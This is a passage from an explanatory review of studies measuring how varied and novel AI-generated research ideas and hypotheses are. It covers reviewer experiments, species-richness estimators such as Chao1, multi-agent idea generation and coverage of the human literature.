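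The review form defined novelty as a difference from existing work and told reviewers to count all papers that had appeared online before July 2024 as existing work. The AI system's other ideas did not count, so the twentieth version of an idea could score as highly as the first. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) avoids this problem by using a taxonomy of idea types to compare the whole distribution of AI ideas with that of published papers.

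Reviewers also had little chance to notice repetition, because they saw proposals only after near-duplicates had been removed, and each wrote only about four reviews. Even without the filter, a small sample would probably have hidden the problem. If 4,000 ideas fall into 200 groups of equal size, the probability that two random ideas belong to the same group is 19/3,999, or about 0.5%. Each set of AI ideas averaged seven per topic. Seven ideas form 21 pairs, so a random draw of seven would contain a repeat only about one time in ten. Two hundred distinct ideas are enough for an experiment that needs seven, but a team of agents making thousands of attempts would mostly repeat them.

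Selection could also have helped the AI system, since it submitted the top few of about 200 ideas per topic while each person wrote only one, but the effect was probably small. When Si and colleagues tested Claude's ranking method on the reviewed ideas, it separated the best from the worst with 53.3% accuracy, barely better than chance. Choosing the ideas by hand raised their average novelty score by only 0.17 points.

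### How much weight the ratings can bear

The experiment probably compared AI ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from the human writers. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, and the rewriting step did not remove the difference. Reviewers may have given some credit for the extra detail.

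Reviewers often disagreed. To measure this, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gave 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 machine learning conference and 71.9% for 1,200 submissions to another conference, ICLR 2024. Disagreement makes any single idea's score unreliable, but it doesn't explain why AI ideas scored higher on average, since reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI.

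The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old, and the 5% figure describes only that model's output on one narrow kind of research. A current model might repeat itself less, but its novelty ratings still would not measure repetition.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings would change once the research was done. They randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

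| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of these final differences was significant when each idea counted once.

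Most of the drop seems to have occurred because reviewers had more to judge after the experiments. Before them, many reviewers assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed that comparisons were weak and that methods needed a lot of computing. An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" had excited reviewers partly because the plan included ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Five other AI ideas were changed in the same way, but leaving out all six didn't alter the conclusions.

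The fall in novelty is harder to explain this way, because the methods stayed the same. Papers published in the meantime are also an unlikely explanation, since they should have lowered the novelty scores of the human ideas too, and those barely changed. Some of the AI ideas' original novelty score may therefore have come from how the proposals read. This weakens the claim that AI ideas were more novel, but it doesn't affect the duplicate count, which used only the text of the seed ideas.

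### Do reasoning models spread out more?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) covered more models and fields in a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research puzzle, some background and the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models received the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. A hypothesis is narrower than a research idea because it gives a possible answer without a method for testing it.

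Seven of the 26 were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other 19 answered directly. Bao and colleagues first compared hypotheses for the same paper by cosine similarity. The hypotheses from the non-reasoning models were the most alike of any group, so asking several of these models the same question added less variety than one might expect. Hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies' models.

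Hypotheses about one paper share many terms, which raises their similarity whatever they propose. The second measure removes this shared part by subtracting the embedding of the puzzle and background from the embedding of the hypothesis:

displacement = embedding of the hypothesis − embedding of the puzzle and background

Suppose two puzzles have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a model's hypotheses for them have the embeddings (1.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.1). The hypotheses are far apart only because the puzzles are. Subtracting each puzzle's embedding from its hypothesis's embedding gives the same displacement, (0.2, 0.1), so both hypotheses differ from their puzzles in the same direction. A model that responds to different puzzles in different ways has more varied displacements.

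Bao and colleagues compressed the displacements from 768 dimensions to two or three and averaged the standard deviations along those dimensions. They did this with three compression methods, called PCA, t-SNE and UMAP:

| Compression method | Papers | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 3 dimensions | Preprints | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| t-SNE, 3 dimensions | Preprints | 7.5 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
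| UMAP, 3 dimensions | 2026 journal articles | 0.695 | 0.896 | 1.3 |

Each method has its own units, so only the ratios are comparable. Reasoning models ranged more widely every time, with estimates of the increase running from about 30% to more than 100%. The compression also matters because, as Bao and colleagues explain, variation across all 768 dimensions would have hidden the difference.

The study found no significant difference in spread between reasoning models and human authors. This doesn't show that they are equally diverse, especially since the study included only seven reasoning models. For three of its other null results, the study also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, but it didn't run one for this result.

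The result also doesn't show whether a reasoning model would avoid the repetition that Si, Yang and Hashimoto found when they drew 4,000 ideas from one model on one topic. In the larger study, each model responded once to each paper, so the spread measures how its answers vary across thousands of different papers. A model could respond differently to each paper and still give much the same answer if asked about one paper 4,000 times.

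### The missing null hypotheses

A set of ideas can also be widely spread yet contain almost none of one kind. Bao and colleagues looked for substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher actually predicts no effect or difference, unlike the formal "no difference" statement that accompanies a statistical test. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the mix over six months would have no effect, reasoning that partisan hostility comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan the person was.

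Human authors proposed a null in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed one much less often, nearly all of them in under 0.4%. When the human authors had proposed one, there was a 90.6% chance that no model did. Neither giving models longer extracts from the paper nor training them to follow instructions made a consistent difference.

The reasoning models, which had the widest spread, were among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis. In a sample of 10,000 papers, human authors proposed one in 1.03%, Llama 3.1 8B (a small non-reasoning model) in 0.33%, o3 in 0.02% and o1 in 0.01%. Average spread can't reveal this gap, because a type of hypothesis that makes up 1% of the human set barely changes the average. Embeddings also may not separate null hypotheses from others well, since "A affects B" and "A does not affect B" share nearly all their words.

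The prompt may account for part of the gap, because it specified hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. The authors may also have had an advantage from seeing early results that pointed to no effect. The finding describes what models propose when nobody asks for a null hypothesis, which is also the usual situation for an automated researcher.

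### Which ideas scientists would pursue

In the survey part of the study, Bao and colleagues sent authors five AI hypotheses based on their own paper and asked them to rate each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

As in the earlier experiment, the raters saw a filtered sample. The five hypotheses were the most distinct available, with at least two from reasoning models and two from other models, so the ratings don't measure how repetitive the full pool was. They also can't confirm that AI ideas seem more novel than human ones, because the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI and didn't rate any human hypotheses for comparison.

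Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. For each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity, willingness was 0.13 points higher, even after accounting for the other three ratings. Scientists also rated the more similar hypotheses as less novel and more probable, by about 0.3 points each per 0.1 increase. This favoured familiar ideas too, because an extra point of probability added 0.31 points to willingness and an extra point of novelty only 0.12. Scientists who choose from a varied pool in this way will end up with a narrower set of projects than the pool offered.

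Automated judges have a different bias, which favors AI ideas. When two language models rated hypotheses for novelty with the source hidden, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Neither model's scores agreed closely with the scientists' ratings. Embedding distance also predicted those ratings poorly, identifying the more novel of two hypotheses about as often as chance would. A team that screens its ideas with such a judge could get high novelty scores for a repetitive pool.

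Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of narrowing in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They measured each field's width as the average distance of its papers from the field's centre. In medicine, the width grew briefly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then shrank. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling in both fields but rose after the release, especially in medicine, where more research involves AI. AI suggestions combined with scientists' preference for familiar ideas could explain these trends, but so could a shift towards questions with large datasets, where null results are rarer. The analysis doesn't identify which papers were written with AI.

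## How many new ideas do more samples, models or agents add?

An accumulation curve shows how many distinct ideas a source has produced after a given number of attempts. It rises steeply while nearly every idea is new and flattens as repeats become more common. Si and colleagues' curve levelled off at about 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000. The curve stops at the last idea generated, so it can't show directly whether generating another thousand would be worthwhile. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of traps. Two of their estimators need little more than the number of species seen once and the number seen twice.

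### Good-Turing and Chao1

Suppose a model generates 100 ideas on a topic, and they sort into 40 distinct ones. Twenty of these occur once, eight occur twice, and the other 12 account for the remaining 64 ideas.

The Good-Turing estimator gives the sample coverage, which is the probability that the next idea from the same source is one already seen:

sample coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of distinct ideas seen exactly once and n is the number of ideas generated. In the example, sample coverage is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80, so about one in five of the next ideas should be new. This estimate treats an idea picked at random from the 100 as if it were the next one generated. That idea is new relative to the other 99 only if it occurred once, which has a probability of 20/100.

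The same 0.20 is the slope of the accumulation curve at its right-hand end, after averaging over every order in which the ideas could have arrived. This averaging, which ecologists call rarefaction, also allows a fair comparison between sources of different sizes, since it gives the expected number of distinct ideas in, say, a random 60 of the 100.

Chao1 estimates how many distinct ideas the source can produce in total, including those it hasn't produced yet:

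Chao1 = distinct ideas seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The example gives 40 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 65, so at least 25 ideas remain unseen. If single occurrences greatly outnumber double ones, the sample has only begun to reach the rare ideas, and the estimate is high.

The Chao estimators give a minimum for the total number of distinct ideas, as *Knowing when to stop* (2025) explains in applying them to catalogues of Gregorian chant. The estimate is accurate if the ideas are about equally likely, but a source with thousands of ideas too rare to occur twice could give the same counts.

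The two estimates can be combined to extend the curve to further draws. If the 25 unseen ideas share the missing probability of 0.20 equally, each has a 0.8% chance of appearing in any one draw, and another 100 draws should find about 14 of them. That would be about seven draws per new idea, compared with 2.5 in the first 100.

The model's sample coverage is 0.80, but by Chao1 it has produced at most 62% of its distinct ideas (40 of at least 65). Coverage is higher because the ideas already seen tend to be the common ones. Published work sometimes confuses the two measures. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines sample coverage as the share of all categories that appear in the sample, but estimates it with the Good-Turing formula, which gives that share only if all categories are equally common. Neither measure accounts for ideas that the model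 would never produce.

### How idea generation breaks the assumptions

Both estimators assume that every idea is an independent draw from the same distribution, which in practice means generating each idea in a fresh session with the same model, prompt and settings. They also require a consistent rule for deciding when two ideas are the same.

Chao1 is very sensitive to that rule. Suppose a strict similarity threshold wrongly splits five of the eight ideas seen twice, each into two ideas seen once. The number of distinct ideas rises only from 40 to 45, but f₁ rises from 20 to 30 and f₂ falls from 8 to 3. Chao1 then gives 45 + 30²/(2 × 3) = 195. The five mistakes triple the estimate, while sample coverage falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. Reporting results at several thresholds therefore matters even more for Chao1 than for a simple count.

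Idea generators are often designed so that each sample depends on earlier ones. Si and colleagues, for example, showed Claude the titles it had already generated. This reduces repeats, so the estimates describe the whole procedure and may not hold if the list of titles gets too long for the model to use well.

The distribution can also change as an automated researcher learns from its results. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and retrains on them. Good-Turing applied to one batch estimates the probability that the next idea is missing from that batch. Such an idea could still be in the archive from an earlier round, or it could be wrong. Progress depends on the probability that the next idea is both valid and new to the archive, which can't be estimated from that batch alone. Retraining can also lower that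 probability. In the paper's model, ideas accepted early can gain an advantage that compounds with every round, and the system may end up never producing some valid ideas that it could have produced at the start. Tying each update to a fixed starting distribution prevents this.

Avestimehr and colleagues also calculate how fast the number of attempts grows with the number of distinct ideas found when a few ideas are common and most are rare. If the probability of the k-th most common idea is proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, the number of attempts needed to find D distinct ideas grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, finding ten times as many ideas takes a hundred times as many attempts.

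### Have researchers used these estimators on language models?

Researchers have applied these methods to several kinds of language-model output, but apparently not yet to research ideas. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* counts the different meanings among a model's answers to one question to gauge how uncertain the model is. It calculates that ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four meanings and some are much more common than others. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies rarefaction and Chao2 to the brands and websites that AI systems mention when asked the same question repeatedly. Chao2 is a version of Chao1 that counts the number of runs in which an item appears.

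The closest study to research ideas is about consumer products. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for less than $50. They generated about 1,200 ideas per session and counted two ideas as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats. When they told GPT-4 to list short titles, make them bolder and more different, and only then write descriptions, 11.7% were repeats. They then estimated the total number of possible ideas with a method based on mark and recapture, in which ecologists tag animals and see how many they catch again. The estimates were about 3,700 ideas for the basic prompt and 4,700 for the longer one.

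These totals are doubtful for two reasons. First, the figure of 4,700 assumes that all ideas are equally likely, since 1,200 draws from 4,700 equally likely ideas would contain 11.7% repeats. But some of GPT-4's ideas were much more common than others, which makes this total too low. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas pooled from different sessions, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. Second, each long session kept all earlier ideas in view, which probably helped GPT-4 avoid repeats and made the total too high. Meincke and colleagues treat the totals mainly as a way to compare prompts, but even that comparison depends on the size of the pool, because the longer prompt's advantage in similarity had disappeared after about 750 ideas.

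### Diversity within a source, between sources and in the pool

When one source starts to repeat itself, an obvious remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends on how far the sources overlap. Ecologists describe the overlap by splitting diversity into three parts: alpha, the diversity within each source; beta, the difference between sources; and gamma, the diversity of the pool. With effective numbers and equally large sources, the parts multiply:

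gamma = alpha × beta

Suppose two models each spread their ideas evenly over four topics, so alpha is 4. If both use the same four topics, the pool also has an effective number of 4 topics, and beta is 1. If they have no topics in common, the pool has 8 and beta is 2. Beta is the effective number of completely different sources, and it can't exceed the actual number of sources.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* shows why the split matters. It compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each of which proposed ten fitness products. The study sorted every idea by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations. To isolate the differences between sources, it also looked at first ideas alone, in random groups of ten people or sessions:

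| Source of ideas | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Combinations in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 8.99 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 5.98 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness innovators | 164 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 | 9.47 |

Within a session, people and GPT-4o without a persona were almost equally varied, with each further idea adding 1.02 new categories on average for both. The gap between them arose because GPT-4o sessions tended to start with similar products, while people started with different ones. Giving each session its own ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, closed this gap but made each session narrower, because the persona influenced all ten ideas. Combining personas with a prompt like Meincke and colleagues' longer one gave the most diverse pool, ahead of the human one.

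Similar starting points may be a growing problem. In a repeat of the experiment with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, ten first ideas generated without personas covered 4.2 of the 28 individual categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

A pooled score can also hide which sources supply the variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the effective number of comparisons was still 6.23. Much of that variety came from responses that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and these came mostly from five models. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Someone who saw only the 6.23 might expect far more variety from a typical model than it would give.

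### Ten models instead of one

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models propose different hypotheses. Twelve models from four companies each received the full text of 50 materials science papers from the AI4Mat workshop and 52 papers from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper.

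| Measure | AI4Mat | *PLOS Biology* |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hypotheses from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of hypotheses from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Vendi Score of ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Vendi Score of ten hypotheses from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

With the number of hypotheses held at ten, switching from one model to ten raised the effective number by about a quarter for materials science and a fifth for biology.

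All ten hypotheses in each set were about the same paper, so shared vocabulary raised their similarity and lowered the scores. Ten texts that all have a similarity of 0.72 to one another have a Vendi Score of 3.1, and at 0.64 the score is 3.8. The average similarities alone would therefore produce scores near 3, and a set with such a score could still contain ten quite different hypotheses if the embedding model gives texts on one subject a similarity of around 0.7. The comparison between one model and ten is more informative because both sets have this problem, although shared vocabulary may also have made the gain look smaller than it was.

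### Independent samples, batches and a purpose-built sampler

The effect of wording disappears if models choose from a fixed list of concepts, as in *The Alien Space of Science*, which extracted 273 "idea atoms" from 16,068 papers about language models. An atom is a short description of a technique or mechanism that recurs across papers, and an idea combines three atoms. Two ideas have a similarity of 0 if they share no atoms, 0.2 if they share one, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three. A Vendi Score of 300 would mean that no two of a method's 300 ideas shared an atom.

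Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the whole list and had to pick novel but feasible combinations. In the independent condition, each model made 300 choices without seeing its other choices. In the batch condition, each model made all 300 in one session and could see its earlier choices.

| Method | Atoms used | Vendi Score | Ideas sharing at least two atoms with another |
|---|---|---|---|
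| Claude, independent | 85 | 56.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini, independent | 118 | 97.4 | 94.0% |
| Gemini, batch | 120 | 182.7 | 94.0% |
| Claude, batch | 235 | 197.9 | 81.7% |
| Purpose-built sampler | 251 | 225.2 | 51.3% |
| Random choice | 266 | 250.4 | 8.0% |

Claude's score more than tripled when it could see its earlier choices. This is a much larger gain than Bisht and colleagues found from adding nine models, although the two results use different units and so are not strictly comparable. Seeing earlier choices helps because separate sessions have no access to each other's choices and keep repeating the same ones. Good-Turing and Chao1 require independent draws, but these can be a poor way to produce a varied set.

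Random choice gives the highest score achievable in practice. It doesn't reach 300 because 300 ideas need 900 atoms and only 273 are available, so some ideas must share atoms. The list of atoms also limits what the score can measure, because two ideas built from different but closely related atoms count as completely different, and no method can propose a concept missing from the list.

Random combinations may make no sense, so the purpose-built sampler looks for ones that are plausible but unlikely to occur to existing researchers. One model learned from published papers which atoms tend to appear together, and another learned which combinations suit the past work of 39,791 authors. The sampler scored all 3.35 million possible combinations and kept 300 that were plausible by the first model's score and far from the authors' usual work.

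The sampler's extra variety did not obviously lower the quality of its ideas. A language model first turned the combinations into short proposals. Ten raters who didn't know where each idea came from then gave the sampler's ideas and Claude's independent ones the same average score of 4.03, compared with 3.75 for random combinations and 3.68 for Gemini's ideas. Each average covers only ten ideas, and nobody rated the batch ideas.

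To test how well its scores predict new combinations, the study also trained on papers from before 2025 and ranked 1.14 million combinations that might appear in 2025. When it ranked them by plausibility alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that did appear, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. That number fell quickly as the ranking gave more weight to distance from existing researchers. At a weight of 0.6, the top 10,000 included only 31, against 21 expected by chance, and the sampler used a weight of 0.7. The test therefore supports the plausibility score much more than the unusual ideas that the sampler picks, although one year may be too short for such ideas to appear.

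Variety can also shrink after the ideas are chosen. In the study, an automated process refined ten ideas from each method, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas centred on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), but eight of its ten final reports did. None of the sampler's ideas or reports did. A count of distinct ideas at the start can therefore overstate the variety of the resulting research.

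### Groups of agents

Teams of agents could avoid repetition by dividing up the work, but discussion can make their ideas more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of groups on 20 research topics. For each setup, they ran 50 separate discussions per topic, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3, and each discussion produced one research proposal. Their diversity scores compare these proposals to show whether separate groups propose different ideas.

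Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader had the highest Vendi Score, 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65, even though mixing fields was meant to bring in different views. Groups led by a senior expert also produced tightly clustered proposals. Seniority alone doesn't explain the difference, because senior agents were more diverse than junior ones when all talked as equals. The study attributes the loss to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. The interdisciplinary proposals scored higher on quality than those from the junior groups, 8.50 out of 10 versus 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge.

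Larger groups added very little diversity. When the number of agents rose from three to seven, the Vendi Score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 and 3.3, an increase of around 6%. The total is more useful than the score per agent because each discussion produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there is no reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to group size. Its small rise suggests that extra agents would add more variety in separate discussions than in the same one.

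Giving agents some independence within a group can also increase diversity. When agents wrote down their own ideas before reading anyone else's, the discussion began with much more diverse ideas than in the standard format. Splitting the agents into subgroups raised diversity midway through the discussion and kept them criticising each other's ideas for longer. These changes may not work with every model, since subgroups lowered diversity with the reasoning model o1-mini.

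Ideas can spread out during a discussion even if different discussions end with similar proposals. Over successive rounds, the average position of a group's ideas stabilized while the ideas moved further apart. Measuring diversity within one discussion would therefore miss the convergence between discussions, which matters more to someone running many groups on the same topic.

### Changing what the model reads

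An easier way to vary a source is to give the same model different papers. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* found that this usually made the pooled ideas more diverse, but the effect depends on the retrieval method because some methods keep finding similar papers. The only method that didn't increase diversity built chains of papers that cite one another. The average distance between its paper sets was only 0.046, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other methods.

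The study also examined why ideas from the same papers are alike. It removed one paper at a time from the prompt and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each part of a finished idea: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts. For any given part, about 40% of pairs of ideas had the same most influential paper, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Sets of ideas whose core ideas drew on more varied papers were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70, but this doesn't prove that forcing a model to use other papers would make its ideas more diverse.

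A paper's influence depended partly on its position in the list. Even after shuffling, whichever paper came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, and no other position received more than 16.4%. Changing the order between runs would be an easy way to vary which paper has the most influence, although the study didn't test whether this increases diversity.

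The benefit of supplying papers may also depend on the model's age. Supplying papers raised the average distance between pooled ideas by 0.015 for four open models from 2025, but lowered it by 0.015 for their 2026 successors. Most of this change occurred because the newer models produced more varied ideas without papers, while their ideas with papers were about as varied as the older models' ideas with papers.

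## How much of the human literature do AI-generated ideas reach?

A varied pool of AI ideas can still miss most of what people have proposed. Checking this takes a reference set, meaning the human ideas or papers that the pool ought to reach, and a measure of how close the pool comes to each one. Nearest-neighbour coverage starts from each human idea and finds the closest AI idea:

dᵢ = min dist(hᵢ, aⱼ), where the minimum is over all AI ideas j

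A researcher can then report the mean of these distances, the maximum, or the share that fall within a chosen radius.

Suppose the reference set contains one published remedy for sycophancy of each of the four kinds described earlier, and an AI system proposes three ideas that all change the training examples:

| Human idea | Distance to AI idea 1 | AI idea 2 | AI idea 3 | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
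| New training examples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New training objective | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Edits to internal activations | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better prompts | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The mean distance is 0.50, the maximum is 0.8, and the share within a radius of 0.3 is one in four. The maximum depends on a single human idea, which may be far from every generated idea only because its author described it badly. The share depends on the radius, and raising it to 0.5 would double the share to two in four. The mean has neither problem, but it is the same for a pool that comes halfway to every human idea as for one that matches half of them exactly and misses the rest entirely.

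In the other direction, the distances from each AI idea to the closest human one are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.13. This mean is low even though the AI system proposed nothing like three of the four human remedies. If the system adds the opinion filter, which is 0.7 from the closest human idea, the better prompts, the mean from AI to human ideas doubles to 0.28. The mean from human to AI ideas stays at 0.50, because the filter isn't the closest AI idea to any human one. The AI-to-human mean therefore measures novelty, and coverage has to be measured from each human idea to the closest AI one. Ideas that neither people nor AI systems have had don't affect either mean.

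### Coverage of 200 human product ideas

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* applied nearest-neighbour coverage to ideas for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. It compared ideas from GPT-4o with ideas from 50 MBA students who took a design course in 2021, before AI tools were common.

| AI ideas in the pool | Mean distance from a human idea to the closest AI idea | Maximum distance |
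|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

Coverage was still improving slowly at 1,000 ideas, with no sign of levelling off. Adding ideas can never lower coverage, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, and its rate is more informative. Ten times as many ideas cut the mean distance by 12% and the maximum by 7%. If each further tenfold increase cut the mean by the same amount, it would still be about 0.41 at 10,000 ideas.

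A distance of 0.478 is not a close match, though it is smaller than the average distance between two randomly chosen human ideas (0.773) or two GPT-4o ideas (0.679). The closest of 1,000 AI ideas therefore probably addresses a related need or has a related form, but it is unlikely to be the same product. The study describes coverage as approaching the human level. A good test of that claim would be to measure how close a second pool of 1,000 human ideas comes to the first 200.

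GPT-4o wasn't the most varied source the study tried. Its table of mean pairwise distances, for 100 ideas from each source, suggests that a different pool might have covered the human ideas faster:

| Source of 100 ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with a random student persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.756 |
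| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The ideas pooled from four companies' models did not differ significantly from the human ideas in diversity. But matching a set's diversity is easier than covering it, because equally diverse ideas can lie in a different region. With stranger personas, such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud, GPT-4o produced ideas that were farther from the human ones on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. These ideas still clustered, but in regions with few student ideas. Such ideas raise the average distance from AI ideas to human ones and probably do little to improve coverage.

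### Are the missed ideas worth having?

Low coverage is a problem only if the missed ideas have value. The same study tested this with an earlier pool of 200 GPT-4 ideas. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea, and their answers were converted to a 0–100% scale. Human ideas averaged 40.4%, and the two halves of the GPT-4 pool averaged 46.4% and 49.3%. Human ideas farther from any GPT-4 idea scored lower, by about 2.9 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of distance.

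This is evidence that some of the regions an AI system misses are worth less, at least to customers. One explanation is that GPT-4 concentrates on plainly saleable products, so ideas far from its own tend to be further from what people already like to buy. Clumsy writing could also make an idea both unusual as a text and unattractive to buyers, but this explanation is less likely because purchase intent hardly changed when the study had a language model rewrite the human ideas in GPT-4's style.

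The result doesn't extend easily to research. It describes the average idea, but a research field, like an innovation contest, often depends on its best ideas, and a region with a low average can still contain an excellent one. When the study split the ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty, people and GPT-4 had produced the same number that were high on both. Customers can also judge a $50 product from a paragraph, whereas Si, Hashimoto and Yang's follow-up experiment showed how much reviewers' opinions of a research idea can change once somebody has carried it out.

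### 219,655 research ideas against the literature

Tang and Yang made the largest comparison between AI research ideas and human papers. They grouped papers into research areas by shared references, since papers that cite the same earlier work usually address related problems. This gave 155 areas in 12 fields, including supply chains, lithium-ion batteries and stem-cell differentiation. They drew 11,520 sets of five papers from these areas. For each set, an AI agent received the titles and abstracts and proposed one idea.

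The agents used five frameworks, or procedures for organising a language model's work. The simplest made a single request to the model. Another searched the literature and revised its idea over five rounds, and a third staged a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student". Each framework ran on four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. Because of its cost, OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 handled only 480 of the sets, all from 2022. About 94% of the runs produced a usable idea.

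Ideas and papers are different kinds of text, so Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from each and embedded only those. They then compared the two groups on four measures:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 | −8% |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | −21% |
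| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% | −22% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | −21% |

The average distance uses a sample of human papers from the same area. The other three measures use "follow-on" papers, which are human papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers. The citation score of an AI idea is a forecast that averages the citations of the 20 most similar earlier papers, after adjusting for area and year.

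Only the keyword share measures coverage. It needs to be compared with the human figure, because even the follow-on papers reached only 36.5% of the keywords. The AI ideas reached a little under four fifths as many keywords as those papers did.

The ideas also differed from the starting papers mainly in method. A language model labelled 90.4% of them as having a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% as having a new research question. One set of starting papers was about graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected objects. It included one paper on random walks, which hop from node to node, and one on a technique based on polynomials. Of five ideas from the five frameworks, four used random walks and four used polynomials. Such ideas can combine methods in new ways without adding to the problems the field studies. New questions were much more common in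 sociology and business.

### How much of the gap comes from the design?

The distance from the starting papers is the least convincing of the four results, because the prompts encouraged agents to stay close. The simplest framework's prompt asked for an idea "grounded in the literature above", and another told the model to keep the first paper as the focus. The researchers who wrote the follow-on papers had no such instruction and had usually read far more than five papers, and some may have cited a starting paper only in passing. Agents that could search for more literature came somewhat closer to the human distance than the framework without a search tool, which is consistent with the reading list explaining part of the gap.

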